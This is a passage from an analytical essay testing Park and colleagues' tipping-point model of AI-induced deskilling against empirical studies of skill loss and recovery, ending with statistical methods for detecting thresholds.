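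It would also be no coincidence if a rival cause correlated with internet adoption, because rich countries came online earlier and differ from poorer ones in many other ways, including how much room their schools had to improve in 2003. The OECD finds no single cause for the recent declines. It points to weaker attention and perseverance, more disruption in class, more absence, less support at home and heavier use of digital devices, among other changes. In its report on the 2025 results, moderate use of devices for learning is associated with higher science scores and excessive use with lower ones. Park and colleagues' equation cannot represent a benefit from moderate use, because in it every increase in delegation reduces learning.

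### Turning exam scores into AI capability

To tell whether real AI has passed K*, Park and colleagues measure AI capability on the same scale. They divide a model's score on each test by the score of human experts, cap the result at 1, and average the four results. The tests cover general knowledge (MMLU), short programming tasks (HumanEval), medical licensing questions and the US bar exam.

| Model | Knowledge | Programming | Medicine | Law | Average |
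|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (March 2023) | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 0.96 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Claude 3.5 (June 2024) | 0.99 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

GPT-4's average of 0.86 is so close to K* that the choice of tests and estimates decides which side it is on. Park and colleagues cite a later estimate that puts GPT-4's bar exam result at the 60th to 69th percentile of candidates, which would lower its average to 0.83, below K*. Leaving out the programming test would raise the average from 0.86 to 0.93, while leaving out the medical test would lower it to 0.82.

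The researchers reply that GPT-4's exact position hardly matters, because later models are clearly above the threshold. On these tests, they are right. The leading models of 2026 match or beat the human scores on tests like these, which puts them at or very near 1 on this scale. Because the scale is capped at 1, it can't measure further improvement.

In the model, people decide how much to delegate by comparing the AI's work with their own. An exam score measures something narrower, since an AI can pass the bar exam and still be poor at questioning a client or noticing a missing document. Park and colleagues accept that benchmarks may overstate competence at real work, and treat their values as upper bounds. If GPT-4.1 were a fifth less capable at a particular job than on the tests, its value would be 0.77 instead of 0.96. That is below K*, but still above 0.75, the value at which the printed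 equations produce a collapse from the simulation's starting point.

If the scores are nevertheless a fair measure, the best models passed K* in 2023 or 2024, so it can no longer give advance warning for general-purpose AI. Limiting AI capability to 0.85 would mean withdrawing tools that people already use. A more precise estimate of K* would change little, because in the equations only people who delegate nothing stay independent once AI capability reaches 1.

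We also can't yet tell from the model whether a collapse is overdue. If each simulated step represents a week, a full run of 200 steps lasts just under four years, and people who began using GPT-4 in March 2023 should have lost most of their skill by now. If each step represents a month, the run lasts almost 17 years, and the outcome won't be clear until about 2040.

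## What studies of AI users show about the shape of skill loss

Researchers have recently tested doctors, students, programmers and online volunteers without AI after they had used it for a while. Many did worse than people who had never used it, or worse than they had done before. But most of these studies compare only two conditions, and a straight line, a curve or a sudden drop can fit any two points equally well. Researchers need studies with several levels of AI use, known as dose-response studies, to begin to tell these shapes apart.

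Most of the studies also test people who are still learning, so they measure slower learning rather than deskilling. Only the colonoscopy study below shows experienced professionals getting worse at a task they had already mastered.

### Endoscopists after three months with AI

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021. From then on, whether the system was on depended on the date of the examination, so the endoscopists still did many colonoscopies alone. The 19 endoscopists had an average of almost 28 years' experience. Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% in 795 colonoscopies before the system arrived to 22.4% in 648 after, and the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

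Patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, and more of them were men, which makes adenomas more likely. After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. But they had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI, so something else, such as workload, may have contributed. There were 795 eligible colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI, and tired or hurried endoscopists would also miss adenomas.

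The loss may be narrower than the headline figure suggests, since endoscopists still found the same average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind. Endoscopists elsewhere have kept up their detection performance after long-term use of a similar system.

It is also unclear whether the Polish endoscopists lost skill or paid less attention. Lenharo reports that Budzyń and colleagues think regular use of AI can leave clinicians "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. An inattentive endoscopist finds fewer adenomas even if they still know what one looks like. The models treat unaided capability as a single quantity that rises with practice and falls with disuse, but attention may not follow that pattern.

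The result fits very different shapes of skill loss. In the second period, the system was on in about 53% of eligible colonoscopies. If detection falls in proportion to AI use, endoscopists who used AI half as often would have lost about three points instead of six. If detection falls only when AI use exceeds a threshold of 40%, they would have lost almost nothing.

Most of the endoscopists had a lower detection rate after AI was introduced, which might suggest a general decline rather than a collapse among a few individuals. But each averaged only 34 unaided colonoscopies in the second period, so chance alone could easily move one person's rate by ten percentage points.

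### Losses after a single session

*When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes an experiment in which Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some of nearly 1,000 high-school students AI help while they practised maths. Students with a chatbot that could supply answers scored 48% higher than the control group during practice, but 17% lower in a later exam without AI. Those with an AI tutor designed to make them work through each problem scored 127% higher than the control group during practice and about the same in the exam.

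According to Knowledge at Wharton, the students who used AI overestimated how much they had learned, even the high achievers. Surveys that ask people to rate their own skills could therefore miss a loss of this size.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three similar experiments with online volunteers. The researchers randomly chose which volunteers could ask GPT-5 for help with a series of problems. They then took the AI away without warning and gave everyone three more problems to attempt or skip.

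| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after AI use | Solved by control group | Skipped after AI use | Skipped by control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the loss. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but anyone with the AI could pass that test by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check together removed 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group, so more of the weaker participants stayed in the AI group. In the second version of the experiment, everyone took a short pretest without AI instead, and the gap between the groups on the final test shrank from 17 points to six.

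In all three experiments, the difference in skipping is about half the difference in solving, so up to half of the apparent loss could come from people giving up on problems they might have solved. They had little reason to persist because their pay did not depend on correct answers.

Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slower and harder, so people become more likely to ask for help again. This would be a feedback loop, which can produce a threshold. Their experiments could not test for one, because each lasted about 15 minutes and ended soon after the AI was removed. Liu and colleagues don't know whether the effect would last for hours or days, or build up with daily use. Frigerio and colleagues also point out that such findings do not establish lasting skill loss.

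The trial at Anthropic, in which 52 software engineers took a quiz after a coding task, has the same two-point design. InfoQ (2026) reports that most of the engineers were junior and were learning Trio, a programming library none of them knew. The assisted group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. It fell furthest behind on quiz questions about finding errors in code. Anthropic reports that scores also depended on how people used the AI, but comparisons between styles of use are very uncertain because the assisted group had only about 26 people.

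Not every experiment shows a loss of skill. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who had played a game with AI help later did about as well alone as people who had never had help. Those who had been helped finished with an average of 0.25 more discs per game than those who had not, with a plausible range of 0.58 fewer to 1.09 more.

### Three prices for help

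A better test of shape needs at least one level of AI use between none and a lot. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, created one by deducting different numbers of points for help. Their 124 participants solved logic puzzles that involved ordering six objects from five clues, earning one point per solved puzzle. In the 20-minute middle phase, one group had no AI. The other two could ask it to reveal an object's position, and lost 0.1 points per request in one group and 0.18 in the other. All participants worked without AI before and after this phase.

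| Group | Average number of requests | Improvement in correct objects per minute |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 1.95 |
| Expensive AI | 3.33 | 1.66 |
| Cheap AI | 6.67 | 1.32 |

These averages lie almost on a straight line. The first 3.33 requests are associated with a 0.29 smaller improvement, and the next 3.34 with a further reduction of 0.34. The averages show no sign of a sharp threshold, but they are too imprecise to exclude one. The difference of 0.63 between no AI and cheap AI has a standard error of about 0.48, so the true effect could be anything from a small benefit to a loss two and a half times the estimate. Even if all the harm began after the fifth request, the group with expensive AI might easily have produced the same result by chance.

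Even the group with cheap AI improved, so the experiment measures slower learning, not skill loss. In the final phase the groups were equally accurate, but people who had had access to cheap AI took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had no AI.

Participants were randomly assigned a price for help, but they chose how much of it to use. Of the 82 who could ask for help, 33 never did. Wu and colleagues therefore also looked at individual behaviour. The share of time people spent working before they asked for help predicted how much they improved, but the number of requests did not. One extra minute of independent work was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers in the final phase. Wu and colleagues modelled each extra minute as having the same effect, so their analysis could not have detected a threshold.

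### Hours of use among Chinese students

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) is the largest dose-response study so far. It covers 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China over 30 months. The students chose whether to use AI, which tools to use and how much to use them. They reported when they had started, and the local education bureau supplied the results of monthly exams taken without AI. Strömberg and colleagues compared the change in students' scores after they started using AI with the change over the same months among students who never used it.

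Six to ten months after they started using AI, students scored 20% lower than they would have without it. The loss was 5% for those who used it for up to an hour a week and 30% for those who used it for five hours or more.

Those two figures fit a gradual decline well. A loss of 5% for at most an hour of use means at least 5% per hour, and a loss of 30% for at least five hours means at most 6% per hour, so a straight line could pass through both. A curve with a sudden drop at three hours could also fit them, and the top group combines students who use AI for five hours with those who use it for much longer. The hours are the students' own estimates from a single survey, and errors in them would make a sharp threshold look more gradual.

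Nobody assigned students their hours of AI use, so heavy users may differ from light users in other ways. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* also questions the average loss, which it describes as extraordinarily large for education research. It suggests that some other event, such as parents leaving to work in another part of the country, might both lower students' scores and lead them to use AI. Strömberg and colleagues reply that drops this large are extremely rare without AI. Only five students who were not using it lost more than 20% over six months.

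The loss in average exam scores, 1.4 standard deviations, looks surprisingly large partly because students' averages across many subjects vary less than their scores in one subject. In maths alone, the loss is 22% of the average score, or 0.84 standard deviations.

Neither Wu and colleagues nor Strömberg and colleagues tested for a breakpoint in the amount of AI use. The OECD's result on device use and science scores comes closest to an inverted U, in which moderate use helps and heavy use harms, but it covers digital devices in general and is only an association.

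### A steep stretch in homework times

Strömberg and colleagues did find one relationship that looks like a threshold, between the time AI users spent on homework and their exam scores. The schools' online system recorded how long each student took. AI users who took between 20 and 45 minutes per assignment had very low exam scores, which hardly varied with time. Between 45 and 50 minutes, scores rose rapidly. From 50 to 65 minutes, AI users did about as well in exams as non-users who took equally long.

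Strömberg and colleagues warn against reading the relationship between homework time and exam scores as cause and effect, so it does not show that students are safe until AI cuts their homework time below 50 minutes. The relationship comes from comparing different students, not from following individuals as they gradually cut back. The fall in homework time also seems too small to explain the whole loss, since it amounts to only 5% or 6% of students' weekly study time, while their exam scores fell by 20%. Students who outsource their weekend homework may well outsource other work too.

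Strömberg and colleagues plot median scores, and a mixture of two kinds of student could produce the steep stretch even if nobody's skill had a threshold. Suppose that students who hand all their homework to AI score 75 in exams, and those who do it themselves score 100. If the first kind make up 60% of the students who take 45 minutes but 40% of those who take 50 minutes, this modest change in the mixture raises the median from 75 to 100.

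They think it more likely that students in this range outsource part of their homework. If so, exam scores may really depend steeply on how much work students do themselves, but the curve could still be continuous. To find out, researchers would have to vary how much homework the same students do without AI and measure their scores.

### How the losses develop

The Chinese students' monthly exam scores declined gradually for about six months after they started using AI, and then levelled off. Bastani and colleagues found a 17% loss within a single 90-minute session. Strömberg and colleagues think the loss came faster in that experiment because the chatbot was already loaded with the homework questions, whereas the Chinese students had to learn how to outsource homework to general-purpose tools.

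Their explanation makes the six-month decline harder to interpret. Homework times kept falling during those months, so the students were probably outsourcing more and more work. The curve therefore reflects both the growth in outsourcing and its effect on exam results. If one student's results dropped suddenly on reaching some level of outsourcing in the fourth month, averaging them with thousands of others would make the drop look like part of a gradual decline.

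The full effect took longer to appear in entrance exams. Students who had used AI for two years or more scored 18% lower on university entrance exams and 24% lower on high-school entrance exams. This delay could occur without a gradual loss of ability, because entrance exams cover several years of lessons, and students who started using AI recently had learned most of the material without it.

In Park and colleagues' model, people who cross the boundary keep losing skill until almost none is left. The Chinese students' exam scores instead fell by about a fifth and then levelled off. However, the students also spent about 35 hours a week in class, where they presumably had to do much of the work themselves. School may have limited how much they could delegate, and in the models such a limit can prevent a collapse.

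*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period, using records from ALEKS, an online maths platform. It compares word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which are harder to copy. Over the 11 quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. In supervised tests, where students could not use AI, their odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to a graph problem, with a wide plausible range of 2% to 44%.

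The supervision is a strength of this study, since the same method applied to unsupervised tests shows a large improvement, as one would expect if students were using AI to answer. But the analysis assumes that the effect grows steadily each quarter, so a sudden drop in 2024 would appear as part of the same slope. The later students were also different people from the earlier ones, so the decline is in what successive groups had learned.

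In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed between 21 and 36 people at a German institute three times over about six months. Daily AI use rose from 52% to 96%. Accuracy on four maths problems of increasing difficulty was 95%, 81%, 67% and 48%. These scores compare easier problems with harder ones, not successive months or levels of AI use, so they don't show a collapse in skill. Hümmer and colleagues had no control group and say that six months is too short to establish how skills develop.

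Satellite navigation has been in wide use much longer than chatbots, and Lenharo notes that it has eroded people's ability to find their way. Park and colleagues give a monthly forgetting rate for navigation, but it comes from a single measured loss, so it can't show whether people lost the ability steadily or all at once.

### Better AI and more capable students

If there were a critical level of AI capability, losses should have grown sharply as the technology passed it. Strömberg and colleagues' data allow a rough check, because their students started using AI at different times. Five months after starting, students had lost about 25% in early 2023 but only 16% by June 2025, even though AI had improved much in between and the leading models had passed 0.85 on Park and colleagues' scale.

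This is evidence against a simple threshold, where everyone who uses a sufficiently good AI soon loses most of their skill. It is weaker evidence against Park and colleagues' model, in which collapse can take much longer than five months. Students and teachers may also have learned to limit the damage, as Strömberg and colleagues suggest. The decline became smaller over time even among students who had started in October 2022, so differences between earlier and later users don't fully explain the change.

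The number of users did grow quickly as AI improved. Few students used it in 2023, but adoption sped up in September 2024 and again in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released new models. By June 2025, about 80% of students had adopted it. Strömberg and colleagues estimate that AI lowered the county's average exam score by 3.4% up to June 2024 and by 9.9% up to June 2025, mainly because more students were using it. Better AI can therefore speed up skill loss across a population without increasing the loss for each user.

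The study also contradicts the idea that skill protects people. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, a skilled learner can usually delegate more than a beginner before becoming dependent. In the Chinese county, students who began in the top third of their year lost 24%, while those who began in the bottom third lost 16%. Strong students had more to lose, which may explain part of the gap. They were also slightly more likely to use AI.

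### Tools that preserve or build skill

Bastani and colleagues' guided tutor prevented skill loss by making students work on the problem instead of giving them the answer. Liu and colleagues saw a similar pattern when people chose how to use an ordinary chatbot. In their second experiment, people who mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the 77% in the control group.

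That comparison may partly reflect who asked for hints. A few people who had access to the AI but said they did not use it solved 89%, 12 points more than the control group, which had also practised alone. The groups had similar pretest scores, so the difference may lie in motivation or in skills that the pretest's three easy fraction problems could not measure.

A 12-week chess experiment provides stronger evidence because students were randomly assigned to one of two versions of a training program. As one of the researchers explains in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, both versions gave the more than 200 students tips at important moments. The only difference was that one version had a button for requesting extra help at any time. Students without the button improved by 64%, compared with 30% for those who had it.

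The students with the button asked for help about five times per game in the first week and 11 times by the last. They knew they were relying on it too much, and many found training less rewarding as a result. They also played 24% fewer training games, so in this study, people who delegated more did not respond by practising more. But the researchers did not report a tipping point, and the students were still better at chess after 12 weeks than before.

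Asking for help did the most harm on problems that were difficult but within a student's reach, and made little difference on problems that were very easy or far too hard. One student could therefore miss a lot of practice by making ten requests while another missed almost none, which may be why Wu and colleagues found no link between the number of requests and improvement. Motivated students lost less from having the button, but advanced players lost no less than beginners.

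People can also learn more with AI than without it. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic, some with AI and some without. Those with AI scored 0.25 standard deviations higher on a test, and the advantage was still there a week later. Part of the reason was that AI took over some of the writing, which left them more time to look for information.

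Tsipursky's other example is a company where 5,172 customer-support agents gained access to an AI that suggested replies during live conversations. They resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and the least experienced agents improved the most. Tsipursky reports that the agents kept some of this improvement when the system went down. They could see how customers reacted to each reply, so they may have been learning from good examples. The evidence comes from one company and the outages were not a planned experiment, but it suggests that using AI more can sometimes improve a beginner's unaided skill.

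## Whether lost skill returns when the tool is removed

Suppose AI capability in a profession rises from 0.80 to 0.90 and people's unaided skill collapses. A regulator then orders everyone back to the older, weaker AI. If current AI capability determines skill, skill should return to its old level, however steep the drop was. If skill and dependence are two stable states, people who have become dependent will stay dependent, because even the weaker AI is far better than they now are. Skill staying low for a long time after such a modest reversal would therefore be good evidence of a tipping point.

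Park and colleagues go further, arguing that people whose capability is close to zero won't recover even if the AI disappears. They write that a society that delegates for a decade "would require centuries of sustained AI-free ...", but their equation gives a much shorter time.

### Recovery time in the equation

Removing the AI sets delegation to zero. The forgetting term drops out of the capability equation, which leaves

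dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)

The time that capability takes to rise from H₀ to h is then

t = ln[(h + ε)(1 − H₀) / ((H₀ + ε)(1 − h))] / (α(1 + ε))

The table uses the baseline values, α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01.

| Starting capability | Target | Steps without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 92 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 78 |
| 0.01 | 0.8 | 105 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 44 |

The second row matches the 77.8 that Park and colleagues report in their sensitivity analysis. But in their supplement they say that the recovery in the first row, from zero to 0.5, takes about 2,000 steps, which is more than 20 times too long. They seem to have calculated the 2,000 by dividing 1 by αε. That is how long somebody would need to reach full capability if they always learned as slowly as a complete beginner, who gains 0.0005 per step. In the equation, learning speeds up as skill grows, reaching about ten times the beginner's rate at a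 capability of 0.1 and about 25 times at 0.5.

In this model, people regain a skill faster than they lose it. With β at 0.03, the skill of a person who delegates everything falls from 0.8 to 0.01 in about 146 steps, and returns to 0.8 after 105 steps without AI.

No step length gives both a collapse within a decade and a recovery that takes "centuries". Even from zero, capability returns to 0.8 in about 119 steps, so each step would have to last about 20 months for recovery to take two centuries. A decade would then be only six steps, and six steps of complete delegation lower capability only from 0.8 to about 0.67.

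Park and colleagues also prove that if ε is zero, a person with no capability can never learn. This is correct, but forgetting in their model removes a fixed proportion of the remaining capability, so nobody who once had a skill reaches exactly zero. A person whose capability has fallen to 0.01 recovers to 0.5 in 92 steps, even when ε is zero.

### Why people stay dependent

In the full model, people stay dependent no matter how quickly they could relearn, because they keep delegating and so get no practice.

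In the delegation equation, people who are fully dependent on AI stay that way even if its capability falls to zero, because of social pressure. Real people would surely abandon a tool that got everything wrong, so this result is exaggerated. It is more plausible that workers who can no longer do a task would keep using a mediocre tool because they would do worse without it.

A temporary ban can also fail if it ends too early. Suppose an employer takes away an AI with a capability of 0.85 from workers whose own skill has fallen to 0.01. After 78 steps their skill has recovered to 0.5, and the employer gives the AI back. The workers start by delegating 2% of their work. By the printed equations, their skill keeps rising to about 0.66, but delegation rises faster. About 20 steps after the AI's return, they delegate over half their work and their skill is falling again. If the employer waits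 another 27 steps before returning the AI, until the workers' skill reaches 0.8, starting at 2% delegation leads to full skill.

In Park and colleagues' model, capability can recover if delegation is limited rather than banned. If a rule holds delegation at a quarter, capability climbs from 0.01 to 0.5 in about 134 steps and keeps rising. This suggests that capability otherwise stays low mainly because delegation stays high, rather than because relearning is slow.

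If people recovered their skill after AI was taken away completely, that would be evidence against irreversible loss, but not against a threshold. Without AI, lost skill can no longer lead to more delegation, so people should recover whether or not there was a tipping point. In Frigerio and colleagues' population model, too, skill returns once the benefit of AI falls far enough.

### Relearning is faster than learning

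Park and colleagues' equation does not include a person's history, so it predicts that a former expert whose skill has fallen to 0.01 will relearn exactly as fast as a beginner who has just reached 0.01. Memory research going back to the 1880s suggests that this prediction is wrong.

The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables, waited, and measured how much less work it took to relearn them. He called the difference savings. Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve*, give the example of a list that takes 25 repetitions to learn and 20 to relearn a day later, a saving of 20%. Dros repeated the experiment on himself, spending 70 hours on lists that he relearned between 20 minutes and 31 days later, and got results similar to Ebbinghaus's.

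A person who remembers nothing on an ordinary test may still relearn the material in half the time it first took. This reduction in relearning time, called savings, can reveal knowledge that the test misses, so a low score just after a tool is removed doesn't show how much skill is permanently lost. However, researchers came to regard savings as less reliable than other memory tests, and in later versions people relearn only part of the material, such as half.

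Some knowledge also survives for decades without practice. Bahrick (1984), in *Semantic memory content in permastore*, tested 733 people on Spanish they had learned at school up to 50 years before. Most had hardly used it since. Their knowledge declined for the first three to six years, then stayed level for up to 30 years before a final decline. How much they kept depended on the level they had reached and on their grades. Park and colleagues' equation has no such plateau for somebody who never practises.

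Maxcey, Shiffrin and colleagues (2021), in *Two case studies of very long-term retention*, tested two members of their own team after even less practice. Denis Cousineau had spent 74 one-hour sessions in 1998 and 1999 learning to find unfamiliar symbols on a screen. After 22 years without practising, he started again at about the speed of his 12th session and soon approached his old best. With new symbols of the same kind, he had to learn the search again. Richard Atkinson had memorised lists of adjectives for experiments in 1954. After 67 years, he relearned them better in the original order than in a scrambled one, averaging 2.9 correct words compared with 1.6, although he didn't realise he had studied them before. The researchers call the second result anecdotal, and Cousineau had occasionally seen his symbols while preparing publications.

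Vocabulary and symbol search are much simpler than diagnosing a patient or flying an aircraft. Still, these findings make it likely that former experts would recover faster than the equation implies. Park and colleagues partly allow for this by suggesting an ε of 0.25 for individuals, citing Ebbinghaus and Bahrick, and keeping 0.01 for institutions. With the higher value, recovery from 0.01 to 0.5 takes 28 steps instead of 78. Yet their simulation of individual agents uses 0.01. A higher ε is also an imperfect substitute for savings, because it speeds up learning for beginners too. A beginner would reach 0.5 in 29 steps, almost as quickly as the former expert.

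### Tests after AI use

Experiments with AI have mostly tested people immediately after they lost access to it. Liu and colleagues measured performance on the next three problems. In the final phase of the puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues, people who had chosen to ask for help placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Either result could reflect a lasting loss of skill or just a few minutes of readjustment.

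In the game experiment from *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, players who did better with the AI tended to do worse in the two rounds they then played alone (correlation −0.31). Two rounds are too few to show whether those who did worse alone would have caught up.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews several of these experiments and concludes that none can substitute for a delayed test. It also describes a study in which people's accuracy on new items, tested directly after using AI, worsened over several weeks. Their accuracy before using AI in each session showed no detectable improvement. If it did not fall either, part of the loss after each session may have worn off before the next, but a lack of improvement is weak evidence of such recovery.

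Park and colleagues nevertheless cite the experiment by Bastani and colleagues as early support for their prediction. They write that students who kept practising with the guided tutor "recovered fully", while those who delegated completely had persistent deficits. But the tutor group did about as well as the control group in the exam, so it had no measured loss to recover from. The exam also came soon after practice, so it can't show that the other group's deficit persisted.

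The endoscopists' results don't show whether lost skill returns, because their centres were still using AI for about half of eligible colonoscopies when researchers measured the fall in detection. Contractor and Reyes tested their students again after a week, but they found a lasting gain from using AI rather than a loss.

### People who never had the skill

*AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes deskilling from two other problems in medical training: never-skilling, which is failing to acquire an ability, and mis-skilling, which is learning something flawed that looks like competence. Only deskilling leaves a person with old knowledge to revive. Someone who never learned the task has to start from the beginning, and someone who learned it wrongly may first have to discover that.

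Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, studied a Finnish IT services firm that had used specialised software for more than a decade to calculate depreciation, the yearly loss in value of assets such as equipment. In 2015 the firm replaced the software with a general accounting system that left much of this work to staff. One accountant had done the calculations by hand before the firm adopted the software but had forgotten how, and another, who had joined the process later, had never learned.

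For two years, nobody at the firm made a required adjustment for the difference between depreciation in the accounts and in the tax returns, because the old software had always done it automatically. The accountants discovered the omission when figures in the balance sheet didn't match. They couldn't have asked for the function in the new system because they hadn't known it existed.

They recovered by several routes at once:

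- They studied the regulations and took courses at the chamber of commerce.
- They copied the old software's tax form into a spreadsheet and checked their calculations against its past results.
- They worked through difficult cases together and wrote manuals, which they could also use to train new colleagues.
- For the hardest cases, they paid the old software's supplier for advice.

By the time of the interviews in 2016 and 2017, the staff were running the process largely by hand, and their manager thought their competence had grown. But the accountant who had once known the work now spent most of her time on it, when previously it had been a side task. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues interviewed only three people who had used both systems and did not test their skills, so the case can't show whether the former expert relearned faster than the newcomer.

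*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a later paper on skill loss at an accounting firm, describes how reliance on software encouraged complacency. Staff paid less attention to what the software was doing, did less to maintain their own knowledge and checked its results less carefully. Workers and managers may both fail to notice this kind of loss, and the firm's work was disrupted only when it replaced the software. This fits the idea that continued delegation keeps people dependent. However, the staff had no choice about giving up the software, so their recovery doesn't show what they would have done if they could have kept it.

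### When the experts have left

An organisation can lose an ability when its experts retire, even if none of them has forgotten anything. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) lost the ability to make Fogbank, a secret material used in the W76 nuclear warhead, in this way. Automation did not cause the loss, but the case shows how long rebuilding an ability can take and how much it can cost.

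The agency's plants made Fogbank in the 1980s. When the agency needed it again in 2000, it had few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew how to make it had retired or left, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009). The original factory was gone, apart from a pilot plant that could make small amounts.

The agency planned a new factory and two years of practice runs, but the factory opened about a year late, which halved the time for relearning. In March 2007, staff found problems with the final batches. An emergency programme failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008.

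TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, based on an article from Los Alamos National Laboratory, reports that staff reconstructed the process from old records but produced a purer material than the original. The warhead needed one of the old impurities to work as intended, so they had to change the process to put it back. They recertified the process in 2008, eight years after the decision to restart production.

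GAO puts the cost overrun at $69 million: $22 million for solving the production problems, $23 million for developing a substitute material and $24 million for keeping the warhead assembly plant ready while it waited.

Lost expertise explains only part of the delay. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that the case shows terrible management, not a lack of technical skill. GAO also found that the agency might have avoided the delay if it had followed its own risk management plan. For example, the agency stopped funding work at the pilot plant for a time and put off developing a substitute until 2007. But it needed that plan partly because knowledge had been lost. In answers reproduced by the Center, the agency says that retirements made rebuilding harder, and that the new Fogbank is at least as good as the old.

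The agency therefore recovered an almost completely lost ability in eight years, after a gap of roughly a decade. That is a long time for a single material, but far less than centuries. The agency had a pilot plant, national laboratories and a customer that badly wanted the product, whereas a hospital or a small firm would have fewer resources.

The Finnish firm had a different advantage, since its software supplier still employed people who understood the work. If a whole profession depended on the same tool, there might be no such experts left to hire. Park and colleagues recommend preserving training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships to keep an institution's ε above about 0.10. In their equation, recovery from 0.01 to 0.5 would then take 43 steps instead of 78.

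Good records can help. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) still relies on detailed production records from Rocky Flats, a closed plant that made plutonium cores for nuclear weapons. But staff who followed the Fogbank records still made the wrong material, and it took years of production trials to get it right.

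## What evidence would distinguish a threshold from a steep decline

Researchers can accidentally create the appearance of a threshold in skill loss, or hide a real one, by how they score and summarise their tests.

### Pass marks and averages

Suppose a hospital tests its doctors every year without AI. Their scores have a standard deviation of 5, the pass mark is 80, and the average falls by two points a year, from 90 to 70.

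| Average score | Share of doctors who pass |
|---|---|
| 90 | 98% |
| 86 | 88% |
| 82 | 66% |
| 78 | 34% |
| 74 | 12% |
| 70 | 2% |

The average score falls by the same amount each year, but the pass rate drops by about three percentage points in the first year and 15 in the fifth. A manager who saw only the pass rate would conclude that skill had collapsed about halfway through the decade.

Choosing the pass mark after seeing the results makes the problem worse. *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, a statistical note for medical researchers, warns that choosing the cutoff that gives the most convincing result carries a high risk of a false finding.

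Averaging can do the opposite and make sudden losses look gradual, as it did for the hundred workers whose separate collapses added up to a nearly straight line. If the collapses cluster around one level of delegation, the average follows an S-curve. Suppose each worker's score falls from 90 to 20 at a single level of delegation, and these levels are centred on 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average score is then 79 at a delegation of 0.5 and 31 at 0.7. The steepness of that curve depends on how much the workers differ in where they collapse, so it doesn't show how suddenly any one of them lost the skill.

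Researchers therefore need repeated scores from the same people. Lining up everyone's record at the point of that person's largest drop makes random error look like a sudden loss of skill. Over ten tests, someone whose skill never changes, but whose scores vary with a standard deviation of 5, will show a largest drop of about ten points. A safer method is to use the odd-numbered tests to find the drop and the even-numbered ones to measure it.

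### Searching for a break

The usual tool for finding a threshold in a set of scores is breakpoint regression. *First-passage-based boundary estimation in functional data* gives a common form of it:

score = β₀ + β₁x + β₂(x − τ)₊

Here *x* could be delegation and τ the breakpoint. The last term is zero below τ and grows in proportion to the distance above it, so the line has a kink at τ, where its slope changes from β₁ to β₁ + β₂. The statistical software package *chngpt* (Fong, Huang and colleagues, 2017) also covers a plain step and a step combined with a change of slope.

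The researcher does not know τ, so the computer tries many values:

1. Pick a candidate breakpoint, such as a delegation of 0.30.
2. Fit the best line with a break at that point, and add up the squared errors.
3. Repeat for 0.31, 0.32 and so on.
4. Keep the candidate with the smallest total error.

Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, a lecture on changes in economic data over time, recommends excluding breakpoints in the first and last 15% of observations, because a break near either end leaves too few data on one side. He also suggests plotting the total error against the candidate breakpoint. A sharp V means the break's location is well estimated, while a shallow dip means many breakpoints fit almost equally well or there is no break.

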